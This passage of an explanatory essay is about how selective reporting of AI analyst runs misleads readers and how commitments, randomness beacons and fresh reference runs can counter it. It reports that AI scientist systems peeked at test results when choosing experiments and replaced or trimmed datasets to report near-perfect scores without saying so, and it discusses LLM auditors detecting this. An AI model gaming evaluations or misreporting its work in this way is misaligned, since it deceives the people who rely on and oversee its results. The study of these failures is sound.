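Hiding the bad run helps the vendor only if the ministry doesn't know how many runs the vendor made. In that case, hiding it raises the vendor's standing from 57% to 68%, while the standing of a vendor that made a single run falls from 78% to 68%. The single-run vendor would like to prove that it made no second run, but it cannot. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) cites a 2009 model by Emeric Henry in which a sender in this position may carry out extra research just to counter the suspicion that it is disclosing selectively.

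Knowing the number of runs helps readers less than the theory predicts. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this on 414 students at two New York universities. One student, the sender, saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw lettered balls drawn from it. The sender could show some of these balls to another student, who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. The higher the guess, the more the sender earned. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. Both students knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

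When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers guessed 0.82 on average, which is correct. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, they guessed 0.64. If every sender had shown their best ball, the correct guess would have been almost exactly 0.50, because fifty draws from either urn nearly always include an A. Some senders chose not to mislead the receiver, so the best guess given their actual behaviour was nearer 0.55. Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough, even though they knew how many balls the sender had and saw them all after each round.

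The experiment also shows why requiring a minimum number of reports is a poor substitute for requiring all of them. A ministry that asks a vendor for "at least three runs" will get the three the vendor likes best. When senders had fifty balls and could show up to three, they showed 97% of the number allowed, so a rule requiring three would have changed almost nothing. Farina and colleagues measured how informative the senders' choices were by correlating the urn's colour with an ideal reader's guess. The correlation was 0.73 when senders had only three balls and 0.39 when they picked three from fifty.

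### What an auditor can find in the logs

The best evidence that logs expose selection comes from Luo and colleagues' tests of two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems could see test-set results when they scored their own experiments. To find out whether this affected which experiments the systems chose, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, with the same ranking on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system chose 200 times from the original sets and 200 times from the altered ones.

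| System | Chose the best on training and validation: original | Same, test results reversed | Chose the worst on training and validation: original | Same, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation results to choosing it about half the time. A system that ignored the test results would have chosen the same way in both cases.

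Luo and colleagues found undisclosed changes to the data, but no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately picked flattering metrics. In one test, the researchers had corrupted some labels so that no valid method should score much above 70% or 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of twenty runs, after replacing the dataset with one of its own or using only part of it. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention these changes.

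They then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such faults. For each of four faults, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when given the paper, logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require all three.

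The figures for selection alone are less encouraging. With only the paper, the auditor flagged 32% of the projects in which the system had selected its results and 25% of those in which it had not. With logs and code as well, it flagged 67% and 27%. A flag based on the logs multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.5, up from 1.3. That is a good reason to question the vendor, but weak grounds for penalising it. A ministry that holds only the submitted run's log would also have less evidence than the auditor, whose logs covered every experiment in the project.

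These systems are old by the standards of late 2026. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a small model from early 2025. Later studies have used stronger agents but have mostly measured other things. Papers by these newer agents can still look better than the work behind them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code produce 117 papers. A reviewer that read only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. But none of the 117 met the standard of a top venue after other reviewers had also inspected the files and humans had weighed the reviews.

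Newer agents can also choose their evidence badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents in its two projects relied on hand-picked examples or on synthetic datasets too small to give reliable results. Gunsilius and colleagues found that some current agents select strongly among analyses.

Better records seem to help mainly by making it possible to check claims. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a research system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments (*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*). In their audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's claims failed to match those records or could not be verified. Three comparison systems did worse, mostly because more of their claims could not be verified.

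### Proving that there were no other runs

A log is evidence of what the vendor ran, but however detailed it is, it can't show that the vendor ran nothing else. The vendor can number its runs and cryptographically link each record to the previous one, so that a missing run leaves a visible gap. But it can also keep a second, undisclosed series elsewhere. How much the ministry can trust the log therefore depends on who keeps it.

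| Who keeps the record | What it captures | How a presenter could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The presenter | Whatever the presenter saves | Delete a folder |
| The model provider | Every request to that provider's service | Use another provider, another account or a model on its own computers |
| A gateway that holds the data | Every analysis of data available only there | Get the data from somewhere else |

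A record of every run takes the least effort if the presenter keeps it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing AI scientists' full reasoning traces, data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can look for incompetent or fraudulent work. But someone has to set this up. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* points out that hiding a search through many analyses used to take effort, whereas prompting an AI leaves no auditable record by default.

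The ministry could ask the vendor's director to sign a statement that the list of runs is complete. Leaving out a run would then make the statement false, with legal consequences if a former employee later came forward, although the statement itself would not reveal a hidden run. Some presenters would probably be honest even without such a statement. In the version of the urn experiment with three balls from fifty, about one sender in six avoided misleading the receiver even though this reduced their earnings.

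A model provider has less reason than the vendor to hide runs, and its servers already handle every request. But to work out which requests were analyses of wrongful refusals, it would have to read a customer's confidential prompts. It could also count only the runs made on its own service, so a vendor that made thirty-nine runs with one provider and one with another could get a truthful certificate of a single run from the second. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, which leaves no record with a provider.

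A gateway is a service through which all runs must pass. It gives the strongest assurance, as long as it controls something the vendor cannot do without. The vendor can easily get access to a model elsewhere, but perhaps not to the data. Anyone who runs all the code on the data can count every analysis. Huang and colleagues' experiment on index futures worked roughly this way, since only the researchers could run code on the confidential trading records.

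The ministry could give the vendor the claims but keep the tribunal's rulings on its own server, and run the vendor's code there. The vendor could still write as many analyses as it liked, but it would have to submit one to learn whether the system had reduced wrongful refusals, and the server would log each submission. This arrangement fails if the tribunal publishes its rulings, or if the vendor can predict them well from internal reviews it already holds.

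Academic publishers face the same limit. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) proposes that publishing venues give reviewers access to approved AI tools, which would produce a record of use. It acknowledges that use of tools outside the venue's systems would remain unobserved. It also recommends responding to suspicion in stages, from a request for clarification up to sanctions, with stronger evidence required at each stage. This approach would suit an auditor with a 27% false-alarm rate, because a false alarm would first lead to a request for clarification.

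### Drug trials and credit ratings

In medicine, a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its trials before it knows the results. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's files to find out what medical journals had left out. The agency had records of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants and had judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that suggested a positive result, and only 3 appeared as the FDA had judged them. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive. The drugs' published effect was 32% larger than their effect in the FDA's data.

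The FDA had the full record throughout, but doctors read the journals instead. A ministry would repeat this mistake if it filed forty reports but gave its decision-makers only the one the vendor preferred. The 11 reworded trials also show that a complete list does not guarantee an honest summary of each item.

Public registration was meant to give everyone a list of the trials that had been run. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that a US government institute had funded to test treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, when the public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 on, only 2 of 25 did. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which investigators might have presented as the main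 result before registration.

Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed around 2000, including the ordinary care that patients in the comparison groups received. Registration also required investigators to commit to a main outcome in advance, in addition to disclosing that the trial existed.

US law requires many trials to post their results on the register within a year of finishing, but compliance has been persistently weak. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 41% of 4,209 trials had posted results by the deadline and 64% had posted them either on time or late. But because the trials were registered, anyone could see which results were missing.

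Credit ratings match the vendor's situation more closely, because an issuer of securities can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish the one it likes. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled this market and found that published ratings can be biased even if every agency's own estimates are unbiased. Issuers gain little from shopping when assets are simple, because the agencies agree, but when assets are complex the ratings differ and issuers can choose among them. More competition between agencies makes the bias worse. If agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the higher of two ratings is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of three by 0.85.

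Regulators responded by making the rating agencies, which are in the same position as the model provider, responsible for disclosure. In 2008 the three largest agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to disclose every mortgage-backed deal issuers submitted for initial review, so that investors could see which agencies each issuer had approached and dropped. European law has required something similar for structured products since 2009.

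Such a list cannot help if the agencies adjust their ratings to please the issuer. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied top-rated slices of pooled debt from before the financial crisis. Slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them, the opposite of what shopping alone would predict. Each agency had raised its ratings beyond what its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Disclosing forty runs would likewise not help if the AI analyst leaned towards conclusions its customers like, because all forty would lean the same way.

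### What journals and conferences require

Current rules mostly cover whether an author used AI, and few would reveal how many runs there were. According to *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, the 2026 rules of NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, require a free-text statement only when authors judge that their AI use passes a threshold. An author who wrote "we used an AI agent for the data analysis" could comply after one run or forty. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure for particular types of content.

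Few authors comply even with rules this light. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* cites a study of 5.2 million papers in 5,114 journals. About 70% of the journals had policies on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1% of papers published after 2023 contained a disclosure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports a disclosure rate of 1.5% for medical manuscripts and gives a likely reason. Readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped. It concludes that disclosure has to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. The low rates also fit the theory, because readers usually cannot tell whether an author used AI and so have no reason to think less of one who discloses nothing.

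Researchers have proposed stricter rules. Besides Luo and colleagues' call for logs and code, Ding and colleagues offer reviewers a checklist that links each item an author should disclose to the failure it would help expose. Gao and Xiao propose a lighter practice that would not require authors to estimate every conceivable specification. Even this would help, as one published paper they re-examined shows. Its way of constructing the sample was the only one of several variants that gave a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Gao and Xiao would also hold journals' own AI-generated checks to the same standard and let authors contest them.

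### Too many reports to read

One objection is that forty reports, let alone four hundred, would overwhelm the reader. A vendor might even like to comply this way, since a ministry without time to read them all will rely on the summary.

Software can do some of the sorting. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) present a system that reads the code and text of many analyses, extracts each decision and groups the decisions into forks. They tested it on the red-card question, using 204 AI analyses from Bertran and colleagues and 19 by human teams. It found 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 317 forks. Only 17 of these forks came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and produced substantial disagreement, few enough for a ministry to discuss in an afternoon. Among the AI analyses, the choice of how to estimate the standard errors best accounted for differences in the verdict,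 and few readers would have thought to check it.

The disclosure also has to include the code, because many decisions can't be recovered from the written reports. Using the reports alone, Balaji and colleagues recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones.

The map is useful but incomplete. In tests on fresh data, a model built on 36 forks explained only about 29% of the variation in verdicts. Repeated builds from identical input found between 281 and 317 forks, although the heavily used ones were stable. The test covered one question and analyses from one AI model. Nobody has studied whether readers make better decisions with the map. The map cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis, so sorting the runs cost roughly as much as Gao and Xiao paid to make theirs.

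*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers respond to seeing several analyses at once, using 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each answered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. For one question they saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and for the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side. All the analyses followed specifications written by human experts, though participants believed an AI had produced them.

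Participants who saw several analyses relied less on the extreme result, giving it 0.28 less weight on a scale from 0 (ignoring the result) to 1 (adopting it completely). Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of all the analyses. They spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it harder. Without the display, few participants thought of alternatives. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or model.

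Nine analyses seemed to help only slightly more than three, though the study was too small to be sure of any difference. If three are nearly as good, the ministry's decision-makers would not need to read forty reports, but someone would have to choose which three they read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues always showed the lowest, median and highest results. The ministry could commit to the same rule in advance, apply it to all forty analyses, and attach a table of every conclusion.

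Even a complete set of runs can mislead if the vendor has padded it. Runs cost a few dollars each, so a vendor that expects to disclose everything could add two hundred more from a leading prompt to make the median favourable. The ministry can limit this by grouping the runs by prompt and model and comparing the groups, but only if the record includes every prompt. It can also do its own runs with a neutral prompt.

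## Committing to a run before seeing it

A vendor cannot prove that its list of runs is complete, but it can commit to one run before generating any. A commitment is a published, timestamped record that binds the presenter to a choice before anyone knows the result. If the vendor then publishes the run it committed to, the ministry no longer needs to know what is in the other thirty-nine folders. Because the run does not exist when the vendor commits to it, the vendor needs a way to identify it in advance.

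### How a seed fixes a run

The seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can serve as that name. Suppose the AI analyst is choosing its measure of wrongful refusal, and the model gives "appeals" a probability of 0.5, "reviews" 0.3 and "complaints" 0.2. The software assigns "appeals" the range from 0 to 0.5, "reviews" 0.5 to 0.8, and "complaints" 0.8 to 1. It takes the next number from the generator and picks the word whose range contains it. The analyst writes "reviews" if seed 17 produces 0.62, and "appeals" if seed 18 produces 0.31.

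*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of two common ways to pick a word. Each following word in the report uses the next number in the sequence. Once the model, prompt, data and settings are fixed, the seed in theory determines every word.

The vendor could therefore announce "seed 17" before making its run. The announcement would prove very little, because the vendor could have tried seeds 1 to 40 the day before and chosen the seed whose report it liked best.

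### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string or to make two different files with the same string.

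The vendor can publish the hash of its prompt today and reveal the prompt next month. The ministry then hashes the prompt it receives and compares the two hashes, which will differ if the vendor has changed even a comma. This suits the benefits example, where the vendor can publish a hash of people's claims but not the claims themselves. The vendor should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise a competitor who guessed the prompt could confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

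### A protocol for the ministry

The vendor can use these two tools to commit to a single run in five steps. For each step, the right-hand column shows what the vendor could do if the ministry left it out.

| Step | What the vendor could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a hash of the prompt, data, model version and settings | Reword the prompt, or drop the changeover weeks, after seeing a result |
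| 2. Name a future value from a public randomness source, and wait for it | Try out seeds beforehand and commit to the best |
| 3. Derive the seed by hashing that value together with the first hash | Use the seed with a different file |
| 4. Make one run with that seed | Repeat the analysis until it likes the conclusion |
| 5. Publish the report and the file, whatever the conclusion | Stay silent about an unwelcome result |

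The order of the first three steps matters most. The random value has to come from someone other than the vendor, and only after the commitment. If the vendor already knew the number to be combined with the file's hash, it could change a comma in the prompt, get a new hash and so a new seed, and repeat this until it got a seed it liked.

A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals, supplies such values. According to Protocol Labs' *Distributed randomness beacon*, more than twenty independent organisations jointly run one called drand, using a cryptographic method that prevents any single member from manipulating the output. Anyone can check a value after publication, which drand's developers consider essential for uses such as lotteries. Cloudflare, one of the operators, says a corrupt insider has profited from randomness from a single source.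 The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a beacon by itself, so its users have to trust one agency.

The vendor also has to specify in advance the date and time of the value it will use. If it could choose afterwards, each new value would give it another seed to try.

### How "verifiably random" choices can be steered

Cryptographers have already faced the problem of an interested party supplying the seed. Much internet traffic relies on elliptic curves, equations that a standards body chooses for everyone. Whoever chooses a curve might secretly know how to break it. To reassure users, several standards compute the curve from the hash of a published seed and call it "verifiably random".

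In *How to manipulate curve standards*, a mock guide for saboteurs, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed how little this guarantees. They had no secret weakness to plant, so as a harmless stand-in they required one of the curve's coefficients, written in base 16, to begin with BADA55EC. About one in 4.3 billion random coefficients does. They hashed one seed after another until they found such a coefficient whose curve also passed all the public security tests. Finding one such curve took seven hours on 41 graphics cards. In roughly two days, they generated about 2^50 curves (roughly a million billion) from hashed seeds and selected three to present.

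Anyone can confirm that the coefficient of one of these curves is the hash of the seed, but the check doesn't show how many seeds the team tried. A vendor that picks its own seed can also try several, and it needs far less computing, because seven tries give it about an even chance of a favourable run if one run in ten is favourable. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the chance of finding a weak curve among N as 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the fraction of curves that are weak. The same formula gives the chance that the best of n runs is favourable.

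Some standards bodies tried to avoid suspicion by taking seeds from famous constants. Brainpool, a German consortium, used the digits of e. Bernstein and colleagues responded by varying everything around the constant, such as the hash function, the length of the seed and the rule for moving to the next seed. They tried about a million natural-sounding procedures, looking for BADA55 anywhere in the coefficient. Each procedure had about a one in 130,000 chance of producing it, so they could expect around eight successes. The first one they presented used the cosine of 1 and had a sensible reason for every step. *New VPR curves* (BADA55 Research Team, 2015) describes how a critic objected that the cosine of 1 was an arbitrary choice, and the team responded with a second curve based on e. In their experience, people who see one such procedure find it inconceivable that there could be a million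 others.

The ministry should therefore not let the vendor decide how a beacon value becomes a seed. It can publish one formula for all vendors before any of them has a result to protect. It should also plan to do its own check of the seed. Anyone could have checked whether Brainpool's published procedure generated its curves, but apparently hardly anyone had before Bernstein and colleagues discovered that it did not generate most of them. They found no mention of this in the consortium's documents.

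### What the protocol leaves open

The vendor can still make many commitments and reveal one. It could publish forty hashes for forty slightly different prompts, run each prompt once, and open only the commitment whose run it likes, which again gives it the best of forty runs.

Research registries have some defences against this. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF, another registry, makes every plan public after an embargo. Checking for near-duplicates doesn't work on hashes, because two almost identical files have unrelated hashes. But the embargo has a cryptographic equivalent in drand, which offers a scheme for encrypting a message so that anybody can open it after a set time. If the vendor had to lodge its prompts this way, the other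 thirty-nine would open as well, though the vendor might have lodged some under another name.

A simpler solution for the ministry is to accept only one commitment from each vendor and keep the record itself. The vendor then gains nothing from commitments it made elsewhere. A journal's readers or the general public have no such arrangement, so they would see only the commitment that the presenter chose to open.

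A second gap is that the vendor can abandon an unfavourable run and try again. If one run in ten is favourable and the vendor can plausibly blame two failures on a lost connection, it gets three tries, and its chance of a favourable report rises from 10% to 27%. The ministry can count a commitment without a report as unfavourable, and require that any repeat be numbered and use the next beacon value. It could also make the run itself, so that the vendor has no run to abandon.

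Rehearsals are the hardest to prevent. Before committing, the vendor can try ten prompts twenty times each with its own seeds, which would cost about $700 at the price Gao and Xiao paid. It can then commit to the prompt that most often gave the answer it wanted. The beacon still picks the run fairly, but the possible reports are already skewed toward that answer. The ministry would notice a request for confirmation in the prompt, like the one that changed most of Claude Code's verdicts in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, but it might not notice an instruction to count appeals.

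Suppose the rehearsed prompt gives a favourable report 95% of the time if the benefits system works and 80% of the time if it does not. A favourable report from a committed run with that prompt has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, compared with 3.5 for the single run in the earlier example. The report is therefore very weak evidence that the system works, even though the vendor followed every step.

At a temperature of zero the seed has no effect, so the vendor can roughly predict the committed run's output from one rehearsal. The ministry should insist on a temperature high enough for the seed to affect the output, at least if it cannot write the prompt.

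The ministry can protect itself most directly by writing the prompt. Alternatively, the vendor could commit to its analysis before the data exist, for example by registering now how it will analyse next quarter's claims. Researchers call this preregistration, and Thomas and colleagues stress that it protects only if the data do not yet exist. The ministry would have to wait three months, and rehearsing on old claims would still help the vendor to the extent that one quarter resembles the next.

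### When the same seed gives a different report

The fourth step assumes that the same seed always produces the same report. On most commercial services, however, repeating a run with the same seed can produce different text. The vendor could then repeat the committed run and keep the version it prefers, and the ministry could not tell which version came first.

The underlying cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the usual explanation for why the order varies, parallel processors finishing unpredictably, does not apply when a model writes text. Repeating the same multiplication a thousand times on the same chip gave identical results.

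The order changes because a server handles many customers' requests together in a batch. To keep its processors busy, it splits up the sums differently for small batches than for large ones. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so identical requests from one customer can go through slightly different arithmetic.

The difference usually doesn't change which word the software picks, but it can when two words are almost tied. Thinking Machines asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It wrote 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

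Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. The ministry would hardly notice this slowdown in a single evaluation, though a provider with millions of customers has more reason to object. The method guarantees identical text only on the same hardware and software, so the commitment would have to specify both.

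The big commercial services have been moving away from repeatable output. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* offered "(mostly) consistent outputs". Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says the setting is a best effort without a guarantee and warns that longer outputs are generally less consistent. An AI analyst's code, notes and report add up to a very long output. Users on OpenAI's forum report in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has marked the setting for removal from its older interface and that the newer one, Responses, does not have it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference recommends Responses for new projects.

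Even a model's name may not identify it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for 24 November says "chat-latest" points to a model that the company updates regularly. A vendor that committed to "chat-latest" could run one model in rehearsal and another a week later. The commitment has to name a fixed version, and the provider has to keep that version available until the ministry has finished checking.

For now, a ministry that wants an exactly repeatable run would do best to use an open-weight model on a server it controls. vLLM, a common program for serving such models, accepts a seed with each request. The model may be weaker at analysis than the best commercial one.

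### Checking a run without repeating it exactly

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates small differences in arithmetic. It relies on the other common way to pick a word, in which the seed fixes a random bonus for each word. The software adds the bonus to the model's own score and picks the highest total. In the three-word example, take the natural logarithms of the probabilities as scores and suppose the seed gives these bonuses:

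| Word | Model's score | Bonus from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| appeals | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| reviews | −1.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| complaints | −1.61 | 0.40 | −1.21 |

The analyst writes "reviews". Rounding changes the totals only slightly, so another honest server would almost certainly write "reviews" too.

To check a report, the ministry would feed the finished text through the same model, use the committed seed to work out the totals at each position, and record how far each word's total fell below the highest one. In the example, this shortfall is zero if the text has "reviews" and 0.29 if it has "appeals". The ministry would then average the shortfalls over the whole text. Because the model can process many words of a finished text at once, checking a report takes much less time than generating it again.

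In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. On two models with about 8 billion parameters, the test reliably detected text from the wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens. On a larger model, it needed a few thousand. A vendor that had committed to a run with seed 17 could not easily pass off a run with seed 18 as that one.

The tolerance leaves the vendor some room. If about 2% of tokens can differ harmlessly, a report of 5,000 tokens has around a hundred places where a different token might pass. Most would lead to trivial differences, but each starts a new continuation, and one might count appeals where the original counted reviews. A vendor could explore these continuations and keep the one it liked. Karvonen and colleagues set out to catch faulty or degraded servers, and their experiments do not show how well the test would resist this kind of search.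 Requiring an exact match on specified hardware would rule out such a search.

The test also requires the model's weights and sampling code, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models, but only the provider can use it on a closed model. In principle, the provider could supply a mathematical proof that the computation was correct without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token to produce such a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a proof for a 2,000-token summary would take about two months.

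AI analysts that use live tools are harder to replay than models that only write text, because what the analyst writes next depends on what its tools return. A web search may give different results tomorrow, a software package may have a new version, and a slow computer may hit a time limit that a fast one would not. The analyst's code may also draw random numbers, for instance to estimate a standard error by resampling. Any of these can change the analysis even if the model itself is perfectly repeatable.

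The ministry can remove most of this variation by giving the analyst a sealed copy of the software and data, with no internet access, and by also fixing the seed for the code. If the analyst needs the web, the vendor can record everything the tools returned, and the ministry can feed the recording back to the model when it checks the text. The ministry would then have to check that the recording is genuine, since a vendor could leave out a search result that supported a different conclusion.

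### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to limit rehearsal without a seed. A researcher settles the procedure using today's models, then registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model that any company releases afterwards, which the researcher cannot rehearse on because it does not exist yet.

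They are concerned about researchers who use a model to label data and adjust the prompt until the labels support a claim. They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model classified each of 100 peer reviews as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before such AI was widely available, so they took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the second, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The imaginary researcher wanted to show that an intervention between the two days had worked, but there was no intervention, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

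Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations varied the wording of the prompt, the temperature and related settings, and whether the model was given one item or ten at a time. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their full results.

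| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Carried over | 26% | 27% |
| Success rate of all usable configurations | 12% | 24% |

On the food diaries, a configuration that had produced a false finding was barely more likely than any other to produce one on the next model. Waiting for the next model therefore removed almost all the advantage of searching through configurations. On the peer reviews, such a configuration was about twice as likely as any other to produce a false finding again, so some of the manipulation remained.

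However, the thresholds were low, so the results may be worse for serious manipulation. Tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% about three times in ten. Many of the 44 successes were therefore probably luck, which would not carry over to anything else. Only two of the 184 usable diary results reached 59%, the level at which a one-sided test on 100 pairs becomes significant. The experiment provides little evidence about a prompt that strongly pushes every model the same way.

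Thomas and colleagues also applied the method to their own study. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

The protection weakened somewhat when the imaginary researcher chose more cleverly, for example by registering the configuration that had worked most strongly on the latest model or most often in the past. Even then, at least 60% of manipulations failed. When Thomas and colleagues considered one company's models at a time, at least half of the manipulations failed, though some of these groups were very small. The method did not seem to hide real effects. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day truly was lower in 55% to 95%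 of pairs, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat measurement on the same model did.

Waiting for a newer model would not have made registration unnecessary. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false finding, and a researcher who had not committed to a run could have searched for it.

The main drawback is the wait. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next release (median 10.3). The longest gap between releases was seven weeks, over the winter holidays. Someone who accepted only Anthropic's models could have waited up to 72 days. The researcher also gives up control over which model does the work, and that model may fail. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either task. Thomas and colleagues recommend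 setting conditions in advance, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, that are precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies.

For the benefits evaluation, this method would block rehearsals that exploit one model's habits. It would not block a prompt that fixes a favourable but defensible choice, because the next model will follow the same instruction. Among Gao and Xiao's agents, those that measured trading volume in dollars got nearly the same figure on Claude and on Codex. A vendor that writes "count appeals" into its prompt can be fairly confident of the next model's result. Once that model is available, the vendor can run it forty times like any other, so the method would still need a seed from the beacon.

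### What one committed run is worth

If the ministry writes the prompt, the beacon supplies the seed and someone checks the output, the report was not picked from several runs. The ministry can then give it the full weight of a single run, and a vendor that makes one run and sends it unread now gets credit for doing so. In the earlier example, a favourable report multiplies the odds that the system works by 3.5, compared with 1.01 for the best of twenty runs.

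A report that wasn't selected for its result may still be atypical. If the runs' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, a run chosen in advance has about a one-in-three chance of landing more than 2 points from the average. On the trading volume question, a single agent chosen in advance would have had about a 40% chance of measuring volume in shares and reporting a decline. Otherwise, it would have measured volume in dollars and reported a rise. Either report would have been sound, but a reader would have needed more runs to learn how likely the other result was.

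## Comparing a report with fresh runs

The ministry can check how typical the vendor's report is by running an AI analyst many times itself on the same data and question. The conclusions from these runs form the reference distribution, and the ministry sees where the report falls within it. The vendor only has to supply the data, and does not have to count its runs honestly or commit to anything beforehand.

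Statisticians call this kind of comparison multiverse analysis. They re-estimate a result under many defensible combinations of choices and look at all the results. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) points out that this method needs no record of which analyses a researcher actually ran, unlike a correction for multiple testing such as the deflated Sharpe ratio. The work of listing and running the alternatives used to limit the method's use, but AI analysts can now do most of that work.

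### The m-value

Miao and colleagues measure a report's position with the m-value, the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Write t₀ for the reported result and T for the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random from the reference distribution. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

A report in the middle of the distribution has an m-value of 1, and the value approaches 0 towards either end. The doubling puts the m-value on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. But an m-value compares a result with those of other possible analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis would give on other hypothetical data. A result can therefore be highly significant even if few analysts would have reached it.

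The ministry estimates the probabilities from K sampled specifications. Suppose the vendor reports a 5-point fall in wrongful refusals, and the ministry's AI analysts produce 200 acceptable specifications, of which 5 show a fall of 5 points or more. The share in that tail is 5/200 = 0.025, and the m-value is twice that, or 0.05.

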